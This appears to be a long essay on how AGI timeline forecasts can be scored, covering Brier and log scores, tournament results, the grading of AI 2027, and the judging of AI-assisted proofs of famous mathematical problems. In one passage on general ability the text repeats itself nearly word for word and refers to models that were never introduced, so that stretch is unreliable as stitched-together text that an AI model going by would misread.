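The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) stayed almost still for six years, as it should if progress matched expectations, and then moved much closer. The date for full automation of labour (FAOL) moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, then moved closer in 2023. Both dates are so far ahead that respondents will probably never be held accountable for their forecasts.

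Passing this test counts against the claim that researchers always give the same comfortable answer. It doesn't prove that a forecast rests on evidence, because forecast dates also move closer when enthusiasm rises, as it did after ChatGPT.

### Agreement from people with no stake

Agreement is stronger evidence when it comes from people who gain nothing by it, but almost nobody who knows enough about AI is in that position. According to the AI Now Institute, 84% of respondents to the AAAI survey of AI researchers said the neural networks behind today's large models are not enough for AGI. Many academics have built careers on other approaches, so they too have an interest in the answer.

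Most of the superforecasters on the LEAP panel have little stake in whether AI advances quickly. In spring 2026 their conditional median was 2047, slightly earlier than the experts', which suggests that AI specialists' interests alone don't explain the panel's dates. That median also doesn't support forecasts of 2027.

But they answered before METR's report, so their next answers will be a better test. If people outside the AI safety world read the report and also move their dates by many years, it will be harder to attribute the agreement to a shared outlook. Between February and December, the Metaculus estimate for general AI moved about three years earlier, but its members probably read the same blog posts as everyone else.

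Like the benchmark scores, the leading AI companies' revenue figures largely reflect what happened at one company, although they might seem to be neutral evidence because customers don't pay in order to support a forecast. According to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so much of the apparent acceleration came from Anthropic becoming a larger part of the total.

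### Correct near-term predictions

Forecasters who understand what drives AI progress should be right more often about the next year or two. *AI 2027* made specific near-term predictions, which readers soon began to check. In August 2025, commenters on *tdko's Shortform* (2025) noted that the scenario had the best AI system scoring 85% by the end of that month on a test of fixing real software bugs. The actual figure was about 75%. One of the scenario's curves also showed AI reaching an 80% time horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, while the newly released GPT-5's was 25 minutes.

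Fifteen months later, the comparison had reversed on the measure that matters most to the scenario. Lifland and colleagues used METR's report to calculate that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have, which put the world five months ahead of *AI 2027*. This supports the scenario only if METR is right about what caused the speedup.

The forecasters' more recent predictions had missed this. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Less than three months before the report, the AI Futures Project's most aggressive model put the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 times by November at under 4%. Before November, these forecasters did share a belief that AI would speed up research less than METR found. Their sudden move therefore came from placing great trust in one new source, rather than from repeating what they already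 thought. If METR has mistaken a one-off gain for a lasting one, they will all be wrong together.

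## Scoring forecasts against what happened

Most of the forecasters who moved their dates in November 2026 had made other predictions about AI, and the deadlines for many of those have passed. Scoring those predictions shows how well the forecasters have predicted AI so far. It is harder to say what a good score on last year's questions implies about their AGI forecasts.

### Two scoring rules

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the square of the difference between a forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. Suppose Nora gives an AI system a 20% chance of passing an exam this year, Omar gives it 60%, and it passes. Nora scores 0.64 (0.8²) and Omar scores 0.16 (0.4²).

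The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Nora scores 1.61 and Omar 0.51. The two rules differ most over confident mistakes. Forecasters who gave the system a 1% chance and a 0.01% chance would get almost the same Brier scores, 0.98 and 1.00, but their logarithmic scores would be 4.6 and 9.2. A forecast of 0% would score infinity, so organisers who use this rule usually forbid it.

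Both are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. If Omar believes 60% and reports it, he expects a Brier score of 0.24 (0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36). If he says 100% to sound sure, he expects a worse 0.40. If the score used the plain distance instead of its square, the same exaggeration would improve his expected score from 0.48 to 0.40.

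### Calibration, and why AGI offers so little of it

A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Perhaps the system did have a 20% chance and Nora was unlucky. Over many forecasts, luck evens out, and a reader can check whether she is calibrated, meaning that events she gives a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. Someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

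AGI, under any one definition, will arrive at most once, so even if a forecaster gives probabilities for 20 different years, one event settles them all. Until then, each year without AGI provides a little evidence. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance by the end of 2028 and another gives it 50%. If it hasn't arrived by then, the first gave that outcome 90% and the second 50%, so the odds shift towards the first by a factor of 1.8. If it has arrived, they shift towards the second by a factor of five. Neither result would show that either forecaster is well calibrated.

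Sarma and colleagues want frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with a record of each person's accuracy. In a tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015, such records made it possible to identify people who forecast substantially better than the baseline. Whether the same methods work for distant questions is still an open problem.

### The 2022 tournament

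The Forecasting Research Institute had this problem in mind when it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. Over four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and tried to persuade one another. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions, out of 172, that were resolved first. Four of them were about AI's performance on tests, and AI did better on all four than either group expected.

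| What AI achieved | Chance superforecasters gave it | Chance AI experts gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

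On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' 2.3% gives a Brier score of 0.95 and a logarithmic score of 3.8. The experts' 8.6% gives 0.84 and 2.5, and a forecast of 50% would have given 0.25 and 0.7.

The same people were too optimistic about green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram by 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air by a factor of at least 30. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both groups easily beat a sample of the educated public, but individual forecasters could not beat two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the trend will continue".

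Earlier studies found a similar split. Sarma and colleagues report that AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH in forecasts that the statistician Jacob Steinhardt tracked from 2021 to 2023. An analysis by the funder Open Philanthropy found that Metaculus forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power, publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures.

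The institute also hoped to learn whose long-range views deserved more weight, so it compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with the chances they gave to various catastrophes by 2100. The correlations were close to zero. It did not make the same comparison for AGI dates, on which the groups were far apart. According to a summary Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute, the superforecasters' median date for an advanced AI system was 2060, while the median for nine AI experts was 2046. The system had to pass a two-hour Turing test, answer expert questions, solve programming problems and learn a video game quickly.

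One of the tournament's AGI questions asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by a deadline in 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the AI experts, of whom only five answered, gave it 9%. Their logarithmic scores, where lower is better, will be 4.6 and 2.4 if he does, and 0.01 and 0.09 if he doesn't. In the second case, the difference will be so small that we will learn almost nothing about which group understood AI better.

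### Forecasts for 2025

The website AI Digest surveyed a very different group of 421 people, who came mainly through social media and a newsletter. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Around the start of 2025, they forecast where several measures would stand at the end of the year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

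| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 41% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is a human expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 88% | 81% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 73% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30 billion |
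| Americans who call computers or technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Although these respondents expected AI to arrive sooner than almost anyone else did, their forecasts were close on most benchmarks and too low on hacking and revenue. The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, partly because the survey form gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of $6.4 billion. But even the more optimistic respondents, who expected revenue to triple, would have forecast only about $19 billion from the correct figure.

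They overestimated public concern about AI, which hardly rose. Some had expected job losses to push it up sharply.

### Forecasts for 2026

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less.

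Todd, a member of the LEAP panel, forecast in 2025 that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel expected. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The AI Digest respondents had forecast a higher score for an earlier date, months before Todd made his forecast. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of contest programming problems, Todd expected 23% by the end of 2026, and AI reached 53% a year before that. Forecasts about mathematical discoveries, which are harder to settle than test scores, were even less accurate.

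Revenue also grew faster than most people expected. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for leading companies' revenue may turn out too high.

LEAP's forecasts of METR's time horizon became outdated especially quickly. When the panel's survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median member of the public expected 3 hours by the end of the year, the median expert 3.4 and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, as the Forecasting Research Institute noted when it published the answers. That result already exceeded the public's year-end forecast and was within half an hour of the other two.

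The panel could have done better by extending a recent trend. If the horizon had grown from 1.5 hours in April at the doubling times METR had published in January, it would have reached about 3.7 hours by year-end on the trend since 2019, 5.8 hours on the trend since 2023 and 11 hours on the trend since 2024. The panel's medians were closest to the slowest trend, though the comparison is rough because these trends are for the 50% horizon. Todd, who had forecast 6 hours, says his other estimates were too low for much the same reason. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, so he often chose a value between the faster and slower trends.

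Some things went roughly as expected. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. They deserve some credit for this, but less than they would for correctly forecasting a large change, because predicting little change is usually safe. Forecasters also expected 4% of work tasks to be done with AI's help by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was only slightly higher, at 5.7%.

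### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is unusually easy to check because it contains many numerical predictions with dates. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace by early 2026.

To reach that figure, they estimated a multiplier for each prediction, where 1 means on pace and 0.5 means half as fast. The multiplier depends on the scale used to measure progress. Suppose a scenario predicts that a company's revenue will rise from $10 billion to $40 billion in a year, and it actually reaches $20 billion. That is a third of the predicted growth in dollars, but half of it in doublings.

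The 15 multipliers have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of them are for predictions about computing power, which mostly grew as predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo instead combined the multipliers within each category first, so that computing power counted once, and got between 58% and 66%. They preferred this method because they were less sure how capable AI would become with a given amount of computing power than how much computing power companies would have.

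The lowest multiplier, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up AI research. The blog Second Thoughts at first took it to mean that AI was providing only 17% of the predicted speed-up. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that the rate of improvement had been close to what they expected, but that they had since concluded the starting level was lower than they thought when they wrote the scenario. As a hypothetical example, if a scenario has the speed-up rising from 1.2-fold to 1.5-fold and it actually rises from 1.05-fold to 1.25-fold, the true gain is two-thirds of the predicted one. Measured from the scenario's starting point, however, the gain is only a sixth of the prediction.

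The 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a typical run of the group's April 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace predicted by the curve the group actually published, which contained an error.

Dividing a forecast's time spans by the pace multiplier also gives revised dates. *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, and its burst of AI progress runs through 2027, from 21 to 33 months later. At 65% of the forecast pace, those spans become 32 to 51 months, which puts the burst between December 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the group got mid-2028 to mid-2030.

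The group raised the grade to about 75% in July 2026, and in August the AI Futures Project put it at 70% to 90%, depending on the measures and the method. New data explain some of the rise. The August version also left out older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, one of the scenario's clearest misses, so the grades are not strictly comparable. The largest error in August was in the prediction of how much the public would worry about AI. The scenario also predicted that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026, but the group had seen no sign of that. The scenario's revenue forecast was too low. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when, according to Todd, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

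*AI 2027* told a story that ran ahead of its authors' median dates, so a pace somewhat below 1 does not mean the scenario failed. Dividing the remaining time by that pace to predict when later events will happen is more doubtful. A commenter on Second Thoughts described the scenario as two stories, one in which AI improves fairly normally until early 2027 and another in which it suddenly takes over most office work. Even if the first story were accurate in every detail, that could make the second at most slightly more likely. METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up research put the world five months ahead of the scenario in November. That estimate bears on the second story more directly than any of the earlier grades.

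### Company leaders

Over the 18 months Todd covers, for the most part only the heads of AI companies expected too much, and he thinks they were only slightly too optimistic. Anyone who read their "within six months" as "in six to 18 months" would have done well.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives a worse impression of well-known predictions. By August 2026, five of the 12 on its list had reached a verdict. The one success was that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses were:

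- Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025;
- Dario Amodei's that AI would be writing 90% of code within months of March 2025;
- Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025;
- Geoffrey Hinton's, from 2016, that AI would make radiologists obsolete within about five years.

The Ledger's results don't contradict Todd's. The Ledger counts a prediction that comes true six months late as a miss, whereas Todd would call it slightly early. It also selects the most prominent predictions, which are probably bolder than most. And it has only five verdicts, so if each prediction had an even chance of coming true, one or none would do so about 19% of the time.

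The verdicts also depend on who gives them. *AI 2027* predicted that in 2025 AI agents would work "more like employees", and its authors graded this as fairly accurate, citing the rapid growth of coding agents. The Ledger graded Altman's similar prediction for that year as a miss. Neither prediction included a threshold, such as a number of firms or a share of the work.

Some leaders' predicted dates have moved later. A commenter on Todd's 2025 article *The case for AGI by 2030* pointed out that Amodei said in 2023 that something much like AGI was two to three years away, and still gave the same estimate about 20 months later. Musk has said almost every year since 2015 that fully self-driving cars were about a year away. By 2026 he was predicting that AGI would arrive before the end of that year.

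Anthropic's official forecast was that "powerful AI", which it often describes as a country of geniuses in a data centre, would arrive by early 2027, so it can soon be checked. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025, described this as very unlikely, but AI at least that capable as more likely than not within ten years.

Todd's rule is hard to apply to such forecasts. If six months can turn into 18, the rule could mean that events arrive up to a year later than predicted or that they take up to three times as long, and short-range predictions aren't enough to tell which reading is right. If a leader says AGI is two years away, the first reading gives up to three years and the second up to six.

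### Superforecasters on their own replacement

An accurate summary of a forecast can still mislead readers about what the forecaster thinks about AI. In early 2026, LEAP's panel estimated when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of forecasting accuracy. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. In a blog post, the institute called superforecasters the most bullish group, which is accurate for this question but may not describe their views on AI in general.

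Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to that word in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). The post had mentioned a debate about the result's significance but left the reasons to the full report. Many of the test's questions concern weather, sport and financial prices, where access to data helps AI more than judgement does. The human scores came from one exercise in 2024, on different questions, and needed statistical adjustment. Developers also enter many systems, so one may eventually pass by luck. Some superforecasters gave an early date partly because they thought the test was too easy on AI.

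Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the value of human forecasters, but its complaint is fair, because a person can expect AI to pass a test soon and still think that passing it means little. The superforecasters' date of 2028 may still prove too late. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems had probably matched superforecasters by July 2026, though not beaten them. This result doesn't answer the superforecasters' objections to the test.

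### From benchmark scores to AGI dates

Most forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on benchmarks, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that they expect AGI too late.

The benchmark results are correlated because a handful of models set the records on nearly all of them. One unexpectedly good model therefore makes many forecasts look too slow at once. Five benchmarks whose forecast errors have a correlation of 0.7 provide about as much information as 1.3 independent ones, by the formula for correlated experts.

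Telling a good forecaster from a slightly worse one takes far more questions than anyone has scored. Suppose events have a 60% chance of happening, and one forecaster always says 60% while another always says 50%. The first forecaster's Brier score will be better by only 0.01 per question on average, and it would take almost 400 independent questions to distinguish that advantage clearly from luck. If the second forecaster always says 20% instead, about 24 questions are enough. Existing scores can therefore be used to identify people who were badly wrong about AI, but not to rank those who were roughly right.

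Benchmarks also have a ceiling, which hides forecasting errors. Todd forecast a score of 97% on FrontierMath for 2030. That forecast will probably look accurate in 2030, even though AI reached 94% more than three years sooner than he expected. Near the bottom of the scale, people underrate small gains. Todd realised he had treated a rise from 2% to 4% as a small step, though on a steady trend it is as large as a rise from 10% to 20%.

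The weakest step in checking AGI forecasts is the one from benchmark scores to AGI itself. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than those with later dates but were no more accurate. The later group did slightly better, though the difference could be chance. Epoch AI gives a possible reason. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued that AGI is decades away, while Eli Lifland's median at the time was around 2031. They differ less over how fast scores will rise than over what a high score means, so strong benchmark results can fit both of their views.

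Second Thoughts made a similar point about people who expect AI progress to explode and people who expect something slower and more complicated. The blog first said that the two groups' predictions "do not diverge" until strong AGI arrives. Lifland objected that there would be evidence before then if people looked carefully, and the blogger added the word "much". Both may be right. If a result has a 60% chance under one view and a 50% chance under the other, seeing it shifts the odds between them by a factor of only 1.2, but ten independent results of that kind, all favoring the same view, would shift the odds about sixfold.

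Revenue is better evidence than benchmark scores because customers pay for work they find useful. Forecasters badly underestimated AI revenue, but they were right that the wider economy would barely change. People who expected AGI late because they predicted slow benchmark progress or weak demand for AI should now move their dates earlier, while those who doubted that high scores would lead to broad automation have less reason to do so.

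Most of the graders also had a stake in the result. The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario and helped write Epoch AI's analysis, and Todd graded his own forecasts. Todd called one of his estimates "woefully off" and the AI Futures Project chose the less favourable way of averaging, so they did not always favour themselves. But their choices affected the grades, as the two grades for time horizons show. There would be less room for such choices if an outsider fixed the questions, the scale and the weights in advance.

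A forecaster's record is most useful when it shows which assumption failed. A comment on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes the blogger Scott Alexander's review of Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors. Cotra came close on how much companies would spend and on the price of computing power, but she assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year. Alexander puts the actual figure at 200%, which shortens the time better algorithms take to provide a tenfold gain in effective compute from almost nine years to about two. Cotra had based her estimate mainly on a study of one fairly easy image-recognition task, and had said at the time that she trusted this number least.

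## Deciding whether a forecast has come true when AI makes discoveries

Scoring a forecast requires deciding whether the event happened, which is much harder for "AI solves a major open problem" than for a benchmark score. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. The Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) credited Alpöge, "with the help of AI". The headline of The Straits Times' *Anthropic researcher says AI chatbot Claude solved math’s greatest riddle* (2026) credited the chatbot. Two people who had made opposite forecasts about whether AI would prove the hypothesis could each quote one of these headlines in their favour.

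When a forecast says that an AI "solves" a problem, a judge has to decide whether the result is correct, whether it is new, who did the work, whether the result matters, and whether it shows general ability. A single result can meet some of these criteria and not others.

### Is the result correct?

Alpöge's proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs so that a computer can check every step. Harrison Dupré's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (2026) reports that it would fill more than 250,000 pages, so no referee could read it. Yet within a day dozens of people had compiled the code, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

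If a program accepts a Lean proof, the conclusion follows from the axioms unless the program has a bug. To guard against bugs, volunteers ran several checkers written by different people in different programming languages. Two of these checkers come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) also records that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out the simple cheat of adding the conclusion as an assumption.

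A proof checker such as Lean can't verify that a formal statement means what its readers think it means. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which is that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. A version stated for all "natural numbers" is false in Lean, where these include zero, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would notice that error quickly, since nobody could prove the false statement. But an error can also make a statement too easy to prove, and then a valid proof establishes less than was announced.

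In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. 4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026) traces theories of this type to a 1954 paper. Physicists use them to describe forces between particles, but nobody had shown that the mathematics was well defined in four dimensions. Five experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross, reviewed the work. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reports that the formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The reviewers wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed.

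The Riemann proof was quicker to judge because Lean's main library, Mathlib, already contained an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis. Two tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. The Yang–Mills committee had to work out the right statement after the proof arrived.

Many AI results have not had either kind of check. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, with Lean code for 290 of the theorems. In about 38 of those cases, according to Xena, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. A judge who counted every paper with Lean code as a computer-checked discovery would overcount by more than a tenth. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of AI-written Lean code, warns that people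 still need to check whether its formal statements match the originals.

### Is it new?

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems set by the mathematician Paul Erdős and made progress on 11 others. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists Erdős's problems, called the post a dramatic misrepresentation. His site marked a problem as open if he personally knew of no solution, and GPT-5 had found solutions in published papers that he had missed. Weil deleted the post.

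A computer check would not have caught this mistake, because Lean can verify a proof whether it is old or new. A resolution rule that relied on Bloom's list would also have missed it, because the list was out of date. The search was still useful, and it would have fulfilled a forecast that AI would find answers specialists had overlooked, but not a forecast that AI would solve ten open problems.

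The risk of mistaking a known result for a new discovery is greatest with obscure problems, because few people know the literature. If someone had proved the Riemann hypothesis in 1990, every number theorist would have heard about it. But even on well-known topics, somebody has to compare the result with earlier work. When Claude produced a partial result about the Riemann zeta function, which the hypothesis concerns, Anthropic had two of its mathematicians compare it with previous papers, while another employee worked with Claude to check it in Lean.

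### Who did the work?

The Yang–Mills committee also found that "the earlier work on which the construction rests is not properly credited". This makes the AI's contribution hard to measure, though it doesn't turn the proof into a human achievement, since all mathematics builds on earlier work. The system may have produced the main idea itself, or earlier papers may have contained it and the system filled in a long calculation. A judge can't tell which happened until somebody traces the ideas to their sources.

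Mathematicians had trouble assigning credit for discoveries long before AI. Grigori Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that he refused the money because the institute had not also honoured Richard Hamilton, whose work he considered important to his own.

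The dispute over another Millennium problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, is harder to resolve. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had proved that these equations can break down, with a fluid's speed becoming infinite. Hours earlier, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had posted about progress he had made with Alpöge. The two had worked privately for about a year, using Claude, OpenAI's Codex and other models, and built on research by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) reports that Buckmaster and Alpöge had obtained key results on related equations by 15 August.

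Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI took up the problem after learning about their method. OpenAI denies this, but says it started on 1 September after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. Even if its agents then worked out every step, the rumours helped, because a team that knows a problem has probably just become solvable will spend far more on it than a team that is guessing.

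People disagree less about what happened in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis than about how to describe it. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) summarises Alpöge's account, in which he guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. By that account, "AI helped to solve it" is true and "AI solved it alone" is false. Most people would write the forecast simply as "AI solved it", which could be judged either way.

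### Does it matter?

Results of very different importance would count towards a forecast about "open problems". OpenAI's chatbot settled the unit-distance conjecture, a geometry problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for 80 years. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* called the result the first AI proof that the subject's top journal would probably have published if people had done it alone. OpenAI also solved a problem that Yuen had left open in 2016. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen writes that he had loved the problem since he was a student, but wouldn't put it anywhere near the most important in his field.

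People also mean different things by importance. The Navier–Stokes problem has "no clear practical value", according to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, even though engineers and weather forecasters use the equations. Smithsonian Magazine reports that the mathematician Terence Tao calls such problems "lighthouses" that attract researchers' efforts. For an AGI timeline, difficulty matters more than usefulness. Solving a problem that many able people have tried and failed to solve is evidence of ability even if no one applies the answer, and it is stronger evidence than solving a useful problem that nobody had seriously attempted.

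The number of problems the system attempted also matters. An AI system that solves ten problems out of 12 has a much higher success rate than one that solves ten out of 1,000, but an announcement that reports only the ten solutions doesn't show the difference. OpenAI tested its new model on several problems in September and announced a solution to one. To estimate how often the model succeeds, a judge would also need a list of its failures.

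### Does it show general ability?

Proving a famous theorem is weak evidence that an AI system has general ability. The system can check each step of its reasoning and easily try again thousands of times. Most office jobs, and research that depends on slow or ambiguous experiments, provide much less of this feedback.

A judge could learn more by setting the system a research problem outside mathematics, such as inventing a way of training AI models that works as well as one people have recently found. The judge has to make sure that the system has never seen the human method, because otherwise the system might succeed by remembering it, and has to decide in advance how much of the human method's gain counts as success.

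The comparison is loose because these models were not the ones that solved the Millennium problems, but it shows why proving a famous theorem is weak evidence of general ability. A system trying to prove a theorem can check each step of its reasoning and easily try again thousands of times. Most office jobs, and research that depends on slow or ambiguous experiments, offer much less of this feedback. Proving the Riemann hypothesis would meet at most a small part of the requirements under most definitions of AGI.

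### What forecasters expected

The theorems came far sooner than most forecasters expected, whether or not they are evidence of general ability. Todd reports that in the 2024 round of the AI Impacts survey, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve an unsolved mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem until about 2054. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof 21 months after the survey.

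Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by December 2027. He hadn't expected AI to do so well on FrontierMath so soon, and he had thought that AI might be much worse at coming up with new ideas than at solving problems with known answers, such as those in that benchmark. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people who predicted the progress in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his July 2025 prediction "pure fantasy".

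In 2025, the median expert on the LEAP panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Murphy and colleagues found that the experts disagreed widely, with a quarter of them above 81% and another quarter below 30%.

But "substantially assist" is a low bar for 2040, when nearly every mathematician may use AI for serious work. The question could then be almost the same as whether anyone will solve another Millennium problem. People solved one of the seven between 2000 and 2025. At that rate, the chance of solving at least one more in the next 15 years is about 45%, even if AI contributes no ideas. An expert could therefore have answered 60% without expecting AI to contribute much to the mathematics.

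The experts were probably surprised by the timing too. If the chance were the same every year, 60% over 15 years would mean about 6% in the first year, and a median of 2054 would mean about 4% in the first 21 months. Both figures are rough and probably too high, because most forecasters would expect the yearly chance to rise as AI improves.

Whether the three big results of autumn 2026 fulfil these forecasts depends on the wording.

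| Result | "AI solves a Millennium problem" | "AI solves or substantially assists" |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes, September | Yes, if OpenAI's account of its agents' work is right | Yes |
| Yang–Mills, October | No, because the problem has a second half, the "mass gap" | No, for the same reason |
| Riemann hypothesis, November | Arguable, because Alpöge guided the search | Yes |

### Waiting periods and company secrets

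A forecaster could try to avoid these arguments by letting the Clay Mathematics Institute decide, but its procedure is deliberately slow. The institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) requires a solution to appear in a refereed publication of worldwide repute, then survive at least two years of examination and win general acceptance among mathematicians. If the institute decides that the solution merits detailed consideration, a committee of at least three people examines it. Perelman put his proof online in 2002, and the institute awarded the prize in 2010 (Naru News, *What are the Millennium Prize Problems?*, 2026).

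Suppose a qualifying journal publishes the Navier–Stokes proof in January 2027. The institute couldn't award the prize before January 2029. If Todd's 7% forecast had been for a prize being awarded by December 2027, it would look good, even though the proof would have existed for more than a year by then.

The prize also combines several of the judge's questions in one decision. The institute may decline to award it because it can't determine who deserves credit, even if nobody doubts the proof. It can then reconsider only after new information emerges and another two years pass. A forecast that depends on the prize could therefore fail because of a dispute about credit. OpenAI has said that it won't seek the prize, which is another reason not to use an award as the test.

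Waiting does give people time to find errors. OpenAI has already retracted three of its October papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Maria Masullo claimed in a draft to have proved a more general form of the Riemann hypothesis without AI, and within hours readers using AI models had reported problems in it. Time also helps people understand a correct proof. Within a week, Anthropic had used Claude to cut the Riemann proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*.

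Now that computers can check proofs, surviving a long wait is weaker evidence that a proof is correct, so a forecasting tournament doesn't need to require one. It can give a provisional verdict within months and date the event from the day the proof came out.

A waiting period doesn't help if the evidence stays inside a company. Anyone can check the Navier–Stokes proof, but the agents ran on a model that was not available to the public, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages over 88 hours. To judge how much people at OpenAI steered them, outsiders need those messages, or at least an independent reader who has seen them. Companies also choose when to announce a result. OpenAI says its agents reached this one on 5 September, three days before the announcement, so a forecast with a deadline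 of 6 September would need to specify whether the date of the result or the date of the announcement counts.

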